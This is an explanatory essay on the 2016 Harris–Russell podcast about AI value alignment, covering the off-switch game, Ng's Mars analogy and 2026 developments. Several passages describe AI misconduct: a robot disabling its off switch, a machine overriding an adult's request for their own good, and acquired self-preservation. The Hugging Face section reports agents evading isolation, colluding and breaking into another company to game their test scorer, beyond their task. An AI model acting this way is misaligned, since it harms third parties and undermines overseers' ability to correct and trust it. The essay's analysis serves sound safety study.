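# Sam Harris and Stuart Russell on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" (Waking Up podcast #53, 2016)

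## What was the episode, and what ground did it cover?

"The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" is episode 53 of *Waking Up*, a podcast by the American neuroscientist, philosopher and author Sam Harris. Harris released it in November 2016. His guest was Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. They spent about 90 minutes discussing what will happen if artificial intelligence (AI) research succeeds in building machines as capable as people, or much more capable. A central subject was the value alignment problem, which is how to make sure that a machine pursues what people really want.

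When Harris and Russell spoke in 2016, nobody had built such a machine. In that year's best-known AI event, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. ChatGPT was released six years later. Harris and Russell began the conversation with basic concepts.

### The speakers and the recording

Harris came to AI from outside the field. He has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, made his name with *The End of Faith* (2004), a book against religion, and has run the podcast since 2013. In June 2016, he gave a talk at the TEDSummit conference, *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?* (Harris, 2016), in which he warned that people might lose control of the machines they build. That October, when the video was still new, Davey (2016) wrote about it in *Sam Harris TED Talk* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on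 large-scale risks from technology.

Russell, who describes himself as a mainstream AI researcher, wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. By 2023, some 1,500 universities in 135 countries used it, according to Making Sense's *The Trouble with AI* (2023). Carnegie Council (2020) dates its first publication to 1995; Russell told Harris that he wrote the book in 1994, and he has been asking "what if we succeed?" since then. A sceptical listener could attribute Harris's worry, but not Russell's, to unfamiliarity with AI research. Other senior researchers knew the research just as well and disagreed with Russell.

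The episode page (Making Sense, 2016) gives the date as 23 November 2016, while the audio feed (Making Sense, 2016) gives 24 November. Harris later renamed the podcast Making Sense. Only subscribers can hear the whole conversation. The free version runs about 37 minutes and breaks off as Russell starts to answer an objection from the physicist David Deutsch, who had been Harris's guest a week earlier. The only known transcript is machine-made and has errors, such as dating a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener to 1860 instead of 1960, so it is worth checking quotations against the audio. Russell's later interviews and books give some indication of what he said in the paywalled part, but his views or emphasis may have changed by then.

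### Computers, information and two kinds of AI

Harris and Russell start with what a computer is. A computer is a universal machine, while a loom or an adding machine does only the job it was built to do. The mathematician Alan Turing worked out the idea in 1936. Given a description of any other computing machine M and an input x, the universal machine produces whatever M would have produced from x. People now call that description a program. This is why a phone can be a calculator one minute and a chess opponent the next with no change to its parts.

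If thinking, or enough of it, is a kind of computation, then building a thinking machine does not require a new kind of device. Researchers have to find the right program and run it fast enough. Turing's result covers only computations, however, and leaves open whether everything a brain does is one. Russell's later views fit this picture. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast interview that followed his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the host Robert Wiblin summarises him as expecting algorithms to be the main obstacle, with raw computing power mattering less.

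The conversation then turns to information. Engineers measure information by how much uncertainty it removes, following the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 work. A message that had probability *p* of arriving carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and the name of the winner in a race between eight equally likely horses carries three. The measure is the same whether the message travels through nerve cells or silicon. This is clearly useful to Harris, because one premise of his TED talk, as Davey reports it, is that intelligence comes from information processing in physical systems. Shannon's measure makes that premise easier to state but does not establish it. The measure does not depend on meaning, so a page of random letters can carry more information than a page of Shakespeare.

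Harris and Russell also distinguish narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI is capable in only one domain. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds human abilities across most domains. A superintelligence is far more capable than humans in nearly every domain that matters.

A narrow system can be powerful, as AlphaGo had just shown, but Russell did not think that more computing power alone would give such systems breadth. At the end of the decade he thought several breakthroughs were still missing, and he put no date on them. Wiblin's summary of *Human Compatible* lists them: understanding of language or common sense, learning that accumulates, a grasp of how ideas form a hierarchy, and the ability to decide what to think about next.

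### Consciousness and the "human level"

General AI is defined by what a machine can do, so a machine could qualify without being conscious, that is, without having any experiences. The phrase "strong AI" can obscure this distinction because the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that the right program would give a computer a mind, while many people use it to mean general AI.

Harris and Russell set consciousness aside because the danger from AI does not depend on it. A chess program's moves are equally strong whether or not the program feels anything, and a machine that takes decisions out of human hands does so just as thoroughly if it feels nothing. Russell later told 80,000 Hours that he had not wanted to base his book on the idea that the risk lies in machines becoming conscious. A reader who believed that would wrongly conclude, in Russell's view, that unconscious machines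 are safe. He does think moral value depends on consciousness, since nothing could go well or badly for anyone if no being could feel anything. On that view, a future in which unconscious machines had replaced all conscious life would be worthless, whatever the machines achieved.

Consciousness is harder to leave out when the question is whether people would be entitled to control such machines. In the same interview Russell said that if machines had subjective experience, people might have to give up the enterprise. He thinks humans have to keep control for their own sake, but he could not accept control if it meant unlimited suffering for beings that can feel it. Wiblin suggested designing the machines so that they are not conscious, or so that satisfying human preferences makes them extremely happy. Russell allowed that the happy servants might be possible, given enough understanding of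 how their consciousness works, but he disliked the idea because nobody would want that life for a human being. Unconscious machines look like the better option, but engineers would need to know which designs produce consciousness, and there is no agreed theory for working that out.

Harris also doubted that "human-level AI" is a real stage in the development of machines. Computers already beat people at arithmetic and at storing and retrieving facts. If a machine lacked only one human ability, such as understanding what it reads, and then acquired it, it would keep its arithmetic and memory and could read at the speed of a computer. Once it matched people in its weakest ability, it would already be far ahead of them in most others, so it would never be merely as clever as a person.

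Russell agreed in part, and his remarks to 80,000 Hours suggest which part. He said that machines are not moving along a single scale of intelligence, and that an electronic calculator is already superhuman in its own very small area. He expected machines to become superhuman over much broader areas. That supports Harris's view that machine abilities are uneven. It also complicates the idea that machines will cross a line all at once, because a system could stay worse than people at some things for years while being much better at others, and people could reasonably disagree throughout that time about whether it counted as general. Such a system might be powerful enough to do serious damage well before the disagreement ended. The definition of general AI above allows for this unevenness reasonably well, since it requires a machine to match or exceed people only in most domains.

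The free recording also contains the value alignment argument, Russell's reply to the claim that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and an exchange about whether AI researchers take the danger seriously.

### "The Machine Stops"

The show notes at Making Sense list "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story by the English novelist E. M. Forster, as a subject of the conversation. Its characters live underground, each alone in a room, and a Machine supplies whatever they need. Hardly anyone still understands the Machine, and when it breaks down, the characters die. Russell explained what he takes from the story in his later interview with 80,000 Hours, but he may have put it differently to Harris.

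In Forster's world nobody has useful work. The closest thing to an occupation is listening to lectures over the Machine, and Russell jokes that Forster invented the online course in 1909. People are comfortable, the Machine looks after them, and nobody has conquered them. Russell still calls this a disaster, alongside nuclear war and the wrecking of the climate, because people have so little purpose, knowledge or autonomy left. Wiblin's heading for this worry is the "enfeeblement problem".

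Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because everything would have fallen apart if they hadn't. Grades and Nobel prizes reward a kind of effort that societies could not do without. Once machines do the work, that effort will no longer be necessary, and Russell thinks the culture of learning might then decay very rapidly unless people take steps to maintain it. He does not trust natural curiosity to sustain it, pointing out that children who somehow survive in the wild without human company do not take up physics or poetry, or even speak.

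This is suggestive, but not proof. Stories of wild children, where true, show that people need a culture to learn, but not that a comfortable culture would stop teaching. People also keep up skills that machines made unnecessary long ago. They still play chess, though computers began beating world champions in the 1990s, and they still run marathons, though they have faster ways to travel. But most of these people went to school and had to earn a living, and Russell is asking about whole populations without those pressures. The nearest historical cases are probably leisured aristocracies, which produced some serious scholars but also a great many people who spent their time on pastimes such as hunting.

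Forster's Machine also raises a problem for value alignment, because it gives people what they ask for. Russell replies that a properly designed machine would serve what people want in the long run, which does not include becoming helpless. So it would sometimes refuse to help, much as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. The comparison is a little uncomfortable because a parent has authority over a child, while Russell's machine would be refusing an adult's request based on its own estimate of what that adult wants on reflection. The adult keeps a skill if the estimate is good, but a bad estimate leaves them with a machine that will not do as it is told, which is a small case of the loss of control that Russell wants to prevent.

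### Later conversations

Russell returned to the podcast in April 2019 for episode 153, Making Sense's *Possible Minds* (2019), about an anthology of essays on AI edited by the literary agent John Brockman. Harris spoke with Russell and two other contributors, the historian of technology George Dyson and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik. Edge's *Possible Minds* (2019) lists the length as nearly four hours. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Russell came back for episode 312 with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods. Making Sense's topic list for that episode includes misinformation and the prospects of slowing or stopping AI progress, along with the older question of how to build a machine that is uncertain about what people value.

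Between those two episodes, the filmmaker Jay Shapiro made an audio documentary on AI from the podcast's archive, which Making Sense (2022) released that November. In it, Russell explains the value alignment problem, and Deutsch, who comes last, argues that many fears about value alignment rest on a misunderstanding of how knowledge grows.

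## Why could a machine that does what it is told be dangerous?

Russell begins with an old unease about making something more intelligent than its makers. He then describes a specific way this could go wrong, in which the machine pursues its objective very well but the objective is not what people wanted. The machine need not be malicious or faulty for this to happen.

### From general unease to a specific problem

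Alan Turing expressed this unease in a 1951 radio lecture. He asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He thought they might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

Russell makes a similar point with gorillas. They share ancestors with humans and are still much stronger, but their survival now depends mostly on what humans decide to do with their forests. The technology writer Kevin Kelly would object that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this doesn't protect a species that survives only because humans allow it.

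A bigger weakness of the comparison is that gorillas did not design humans or choose what humans would want, whereas AI developers at least try to choose what their machines will do. The gorilla story suggests that less intelligent beings can lose control of their future, but it does not show engineers what to fix.

In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is an early form of the value alignment problem. The condition about interference matters as much as the part about purpose. If people can stop the machine and correct it, a badly chosen purpose wastes some time and perhaps does some damage, but otherwise they have to get the purpose right the first time.

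### How a wrong objective does damage

Russell's oldest example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly that, so his food, drink and family turned to gold. The wish was clear, but it left out nearly everything else Midas cared about.

The modern version is a machine with an objective most people would call good, which is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. A machine that took this literally might give tumours to much of the human population, because running millions of experiments at once is faster than waiting for patients to fall ill. Nobody would have thought to forbid this, since no human researcher would need to be told.

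A small calculation shows why a powerful optimiser (a system that searches for the plan with the highest score) tends towards such extremes. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between cancer research and clean water, and its objective gives one point for each unit that goes to research. Giving research 99 units and water one scores 99, while giving research all 100 scores 100, so the machine takes the last unit from water to gain one point. Clean water has no weight in the score, so the machine will give it up for any gain in research, however small. A weaker machine that compared only a few ordinary splits might never consider the extreme one, so the same objective can look safe until the machine gets better at searching.

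Adding clean water to the objective would improve it, but Russell doubts that people can write a complete one. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) summarises his view that nobody can include every goal, exception and caveat and weight each correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

In the episode, Russell cites tax law as evidence. Governments have been writing tax rules for thousands of years, with expert help and strong reasons to get them right, yet people still find ways to obey the rules while paying much less than lawmakers intended. The comparison is imperfect, because taxpayers want to keep their money before any law exists, while the kind of machine Russell describes has no aim until somebody gives it one. Tax law is closer to the case where engineers add a list of prohibitions to a machine that already has an objective.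 Tax systems also raise a great deal of money despite the loopholes, partly because legislators can close a loophole after someone has used it. That remedy depends on Wiener's condition that the people who wrote the rules are still in charge.

Russell thinks people might not be able to stop a machine much more intelligent than they are. He describes the result as a "chess match for the whole world", with the machine pursuing one objective and humanity trying to protect everything that objective leaves out. The obvious response, which Turing suggested, is to turn off the power. But a machine that can plan will anticipate this. It doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to prevent it, because it can't achieve its objective if it is switched off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In his 2019 article, he compares "just switch it off" with planning to beat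 AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares.

That article also gives an example from existing technology. Russell says that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks have learned to manipulate users' preferences, with disastrous consequences for democracy. The political damage is hard to measure, and researchers disagree about it. But maximising clicks is clearly not the same as giving users what they would want on reflection, so the example does show a measurable objective replacing the real one. The companies can change their algorithms whenever they choose, so the example does not illustrate the chess match.

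### Deutsch's objection

Harris raised an objection that he attributed to David Deutsch. As Harris reports it, Deutsch expects a superintelligence to have better ethics than people have now, because ethics improves with knowledge. On this view, people should not fear wiser machines, just as they do not usually fear wiser descendants. Russell called this idea "a nice dream", but the free recording ends before he explains why.

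Deutsch's own account of ethics is more careful than this. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, the transcript of an earlier conversation that Harris (2016) had already published, Deutsch says that morality, like science, rests on reason. In his view, people guess at moral ideas, criticise them and keep the ones that survive. Since any current idea may be mistaken, protecting the means of improving moral knowledge matters more than protecting any particular piece of it. Deutsch thinks it follows directly from this that slavery is wrong.

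On this account, moral progress is possible but does not come automatically with intelligence. It comes from criticism, and a machine that treated its objective as beyond criticism would not take part in that process. Deutsch also told Harris that nothing guarantees the survival of civilisation or the human species, and that collective suicide could, in some circumstances, be the right choice for humanity. He was not discussing AI, but the remark makes his view less reassuring, since a machine with better ethics than ours might not reach conclusions that are good for us.

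Deutsch does seem relaxed about the machines themselves. The host of a later interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, describes him as believing that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, and one of its topics is whether AGIs and teenagers present the same problem. Parents cannot dictate what their children will value, and most children turn out reasonably well. But a teenager grows up among millions of people of similar ability who can argue back and, if necessary, call the police, whereas a superintelligence would by definition have no human peers.

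Russell's 2019 article suggests how he might have finished his answer to Harris. It draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence*, and Russell traces it to David Hume. Russell's example is a self-driving car. Its passengers can give it any address, and it will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. Similarly, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to earn a reward, can be given any reward signal, whether for making paper clips or for calculating digits of pi.

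The roboticist Rodney Brooks has raised an objection similar to Deutsch's. He thinks any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the program might understand this, but would have no reason to stop if its objective gave no weight to those problems.

This is a good answer to the idea that a machine that knows human values will act on them, but it does not address Deutsch's main point. He is talking about minds that can question anything, including their own goals, and a car does not think about whether its destination is worth reaching. Russell would say that a machine questions its goals only if doing so serves a goal it already has. Deutsch would probably say that a machine that cannot question its goals is not a general intelligence. The examples of the car and the reward signal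 do not settle which of them is right, because nobody disputes that those systems take their goals from outside.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. It doesn't establish which goals developers are likely to produce with the methods they use. This may be enough for Russell's purposes, since a serious possibility of disaster is a reason for precautions, but it doesn't show that disaster is the likely outcome.

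### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell was already working on a remedy when he spoke to Harris. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), he and his co-authors asked when a robot would have a reason to let a human switch it off. Their robot is designed to pursue whatever the human wants but is not certain what that is. It is considering an action and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

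Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human, and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Suppose also that the human knows which value is correct and always makes the right decision.

| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

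Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. So the robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, and its goal of serving the human is enough to make it do this without a separate rule about obedience.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. If *U* is the value of the action to the human, and the human always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of the average good that waiting allows, E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), and the average harm that it prevents, E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0). In the example, these are 8 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible.

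A robot with a fixed objective, by contrast, can have a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose its designers tell it that the action is worth 4, and it takes this as settled. If the human switches it off, the robot learns nothing about the action's value and loses the 4 points. If it expects this to happen one time in five, waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 it gets by acting at once and disabling the switch. In *The flaws that make today’s AI architecture unsafe*, the later 80,000 Hours interview, Russell describes the same failure in a machine that carries on with the best plan for the objective people gave it, even when they tell it to stop because it is destroying the world.

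The result depends heavily on the assumption that the human judges correctly. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which beats acting at once if the human errs less than a third of the time. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot will override a human who errs more than about 2% of the time. A robot that learns more about what people want will therefore become less likely to defer to them, unless they are very reliable judges.

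The paper recognises this problem and gives an example where overriding the human is right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But adults may look rather like toddlers to a superintelligence, and the same reasoning would then count against giving adults a switch.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but this does not show that uncertainty is enough.

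Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which makes the idea less promising for very capable systems. They also point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about human preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

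This result is about a simple game, but it shows that a machine can pursue a goal and still accept correction, despite what the coffee example might suggest.

### The Hugging Face incident

For years the best evidence for Russell's argument came from thought experiments and fairly harmless cases of software exploiting its scoring rules. A more serious case occurred in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions) running at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Staff from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated.

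According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They had been looking for a way to fool the program that scored their test. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

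This looks a lot like the first half of Russell's argument. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at a certain kind of work. The agents pursued a passing score and did not give the privacy of another company's computers enough weight to stop. It also fits Russell's answer to Brooks, since the agents could tell that they were going beyond their task but carried on.

METR's investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Conclusions about motive are probably the most fragile because they rely partly on what the agents wrote while reasoning.

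The incident is also an imperfect example of a machine with a fixed objective. Large language models learn first by imitating human writing and then through further training that rewards some kinds of behaviour, and nobody can yet inspect the resulting model and determine exactly what it is trying to achieve. The agents may have been pursuing a high score in something like Russell's sense, or they may have picked up a habit of getting past obstacles that happened to be harmful here. The test required them to break into software, so a break-in is less surprising than it would be from an agent asked to book a flight.

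Even on the reading most favourable to Russell, one incident cannot show what a superintelligence would do. The agents got out of the limits OpenAI had set, but they did not stop people from investigating them afterwards or from changing the systems they ran on. The incident supports the claim that capable systems can pursue the wrong thing at other people's expense. It supports the claim that people would lose the chess match only indirectly, because hundreds of agents cooperated in ways their developer had not intended, and more capable agents would presumably be harder to contain.

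Researchers have interpreted it differently. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot". In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich agreed that the agents were rogue "in some sense", but compared them to an ordinary program that damages a user's files before anyone can stop it. His comparison makes the agents less mysterious but no safer, since a runaway program does not normally recruit others or look for a way around the people trying to control it.

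It would also be a mistake to judge all current systems by this case. Eight months earlier, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", but that he was very worried about future ones. The incident gives some support to his worry without refuting his view of current models, because a model can behave well in most conversations and still do something alarming under unusual pressure.

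### What Russell said in 2026

Russell has changed some of his emphasis since 2016. At a conference in India in November 2026, he warned of a "significant loss of control" as AI agents gain autonomy (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*, 2026). He also said that machines could acquire a drive for self-preservation in a second way, by learning it from the human data they are trained on, and might then act pre-emptively against people (Hindustan Times, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, 2026).

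In the coffee argument, by contrast, the machine protects itself only because it needs to survive to do its job. The robot in the off-switch game accepts correction because its only aim is to serve the human. A system that had copied a wish to survive from human writing would have an aim of its own, and the proposed remedy, uncertainty about human preferences, would not necessarily make it give up that aim. Imitation could also pass on human decency, which would partly support the comparison between machines and descendants. But people can't count on a system to copy only their better qualities.

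In October, Russell discussed the value alignment problem in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just abandoned a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said.

He also said that he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Internetua. He argued that the word leads people to think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what people want and matches their wishes perfectly, which he considers unattainable. He also objected to the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. He said that fixed objectives worked well enough in the laboratory, where a robot could do little more than go to the lift or greet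 a visitor, and its designers could foresee most of the consequences. They stop working once a system has many more options and acts in the real world.

This is less of a retreat than the headline suggests. The 2016 paper already assumed that people could not write down their preferences correctly, and its robot accepted correction because it was uncertain about them. Russell rejects the hope, which Midas shared, of getting the objective right in advance. His alternative still needs people who can judge what machines more capable than themselves propose to do. Russell does not want to leave that judgement to the developers. In the same interview he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for governments to certify models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.

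## Is worrying about AI like worrying about overpopulation on Mars?

Certifying models or redesigning them to accept correction would make little sense if the danger were centuries away, as Andrew Ng thought it was. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and helped start the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera, and by 2015 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. His comparison with Mars is probably the best-known argument for not worrying yet.

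### What Ng said

Ng made the remark in a 2015 interview with the website Fusion, which is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not "work on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He added that people might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

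Later versions differ in how much they claim. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted, Ng added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet" and complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". He was milder at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." But Ng did not object to other people setting up committees to study the question, as long as he did not have to sit on one. Russell could accept that version because it is only about how Ng spends his own time, whereas the Quora answer is about what governments should do.

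The most memorable of Ng's claims is that the danger is hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. His best evidence was machine translation. He told Splinter's interviewer that translation systems had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in some very different way, and that human-level AI would need new algorithms and ideas. This was a good reason to think that something was missing, but it didn't show that finding it would take centuries. In the Quora answer, Ng admitted that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come.

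He also saw no realistic path from the software of the time to machines that "turn evil". Russell's dangerous machine has no malice, so the claim is a stronger objection without the word "evil". Almost all the commercial value of deep learning then came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs tagged with what is in them. Improving a translation program trained this way makes it better at translating, and it is hard to say at what point it would start making plans or trying to stop people from switching it off. Anyone who expected loss of control had to explain what engineers would add to cause it.

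The claim that work now would be unproductive could be true even if the danger were close. A commenter on OphilaDros's *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), noticed that Ng's real objection was that he could not see a fruitful open problem. Researchers need a question they can make progress on, and being worried does not give them one. A reply in the same discussion was that people who are very unsure when the danger will come should not be confident that they have enough time.

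### When to start preparing

Russell develops that reply with an asteroid example. The example and wording come from his 2019 article, which he based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, not from the podcast. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. An emergency project would start immediately, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. So the time to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on the date of the danger.

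Suppose the asteroid is 50 years away, and a defence will take 5 years with probability 0.4, 20 years with probability 0.4, or 45 years with probability 0.2.

| Years left when work starts | Chance of being ready in time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
| 40 | 80% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 1 | 0% |

Preparation takes 19 years on average, but a government that allowed 20 years would still have a one-in-five chance of being too late. Waiting only ten years carries the same risk, even though the asteroid would still be 40 years away.

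The date of AI's arrival is also uncertain, which strengthens Russell's argument. Someone might be 90% sure that the danger is 200 years away but allow a 10% chance that it is only 20 years away. With the same preparation times as before, work that starts now comes too late only if the danger arrives early and the defence takes 45 years, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If work starts in ten years, the early case leaves time for only the quickest defence, and the probability of failure rises to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. So a person who mostly agrees with Ng would still triple the risk by waiting. Russell's argument did not depend on superintelligence being near, and he had himself answered "more than 25 years" in a survey.

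### Would early work be wasted?

The asteroid analogy makes preparing early for AI look easier than it is. Engineers already know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, so a year of work in 2019 is worth about as much as a year of work in 2060. But in 2016 nobody knew how a superintelligence would work internally, or even what the next decade's AI systems would look like.

The calculation above is sensitive to how useful early work is. Suppose that work in the first ten years is only half as useful, because much of it concerns machines that nobody ends up building. Starting at once then gives the equivalent of 15 years' preparation before an early arrival. That is still enough for only the quickest defence, so the probability of failure is 6%, the same as for waiting. The calculation exaggerates the effect because it moves in large steps, whereas in practice half-useful work would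 usually help a bit. But Ng's best objection still holds against the asteroid comparison, because the benefit of starting early depends on how much the early work helps.

Some of that work is now ten years old, long enough to judge whether it was useful. In June 2016, five months before the podcast, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot as its running example. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the job. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might stop looking for it.

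This problem carried over from floor cleaning to language models almost unchanged, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of The Batch, the newsletter that Ng's company publishes, reports that OpenAI blamed its agents' behaviour partly on training that had reinforced cheating.

The researchers of 2016 were less successful at finding solutions. They suggested several fixes for reward hacking, but a decade later one of the leading developers was still training models that cheated. The off-switch work of the same year is also hard to apply to language models, whose aims remain unclear. It seems people can describe a problem correctly without knowing which machine will have it, as Wiener did in 1960, but they need to know much more about the machine to fix it. The early work is therefore worth something, though probably less than one would expect from the asteroid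 analogy.

Early work also produced people who knew the subject. Amodei had worked with Ng earlier in his career, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). Amodei later founded Anthropic with Olah and others. People dispute whether this made the world safer, since Anthropic also competes to build the most capable models.

### Who is going to Mars?

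Russell's other reply is that the comparison is false, because governments and companies are already putting vast resources into making AI more capable. The comparison sounds convincing because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, and it seems unlikely that anyone ever will. Russell suggests a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars "with no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat" on arrival.

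The resources have grown enormously since he wrote that. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). It was the largest such offering on record.

Russell's version is also slanted. Settlers without air would die within minutes, so no real expedition would forget to bring any. Similarly, AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix a product that doesn't do what customers want. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument, that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will take care of any serious risks from AI. Russell replies that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and preventing it, and that the culture Pinker relies on did not prevent Chernobyl or Fukushima.

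Another problem with leaving it to the market is that customers only complain about faults they can see. A model that behaves well until it has a good deal of power is more like a Mars colony whose air supply fails in its third year. Developers now employ safety researchers and sometimes abandon a model because of what they find, as OpenAI did in October, so "no consideration" is no longer a fair description, though it is still fair to ask whether they do enough.

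### What machines could do in 2016 and 2026

In the podcast, Russell gave a cautious account of what machines could do. He saw the "beginning" of generality in DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play old Atari video games. Using only the pixels on the screen and the score, the same design learned dozens of games. The learning method was fairly general, but each trained copy could play only the game it had learned, so it was still narrow AI. Russell also said that nobody knew how to make machines do creative science.

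In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI published the proof, along with a version a computer can check, and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A month later, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

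Mathematics is a favourable case for machines because a computer can check a proof. A system can make many attempts and find out which work, whereas a biologist has to wait for an experiment. People had also chosen these problems, and choosing a good question is a large part of science. Signs of progress outside mathematics are harder to interpret. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a system of virus enzymes. According to The Batch, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre told reporters that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts.

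Even with these reservations, Russell's remark about creative science is out of date, at least for mathematics. It was reasonable when he made it, which counts against Ng because it shows how little the state of the art in one year reveals about the next ten. Ng was right that supervised learning would not be enough. Today's language models learn first from huge amounts of unlabelled text, an approach he had called promising in his Quora answer. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind these models, in June 2017, only seven months after the podcast. The missing ideas that Ng expected did arrive, and they closed much of the gap he had seen between the AI of the time and human-level AI.

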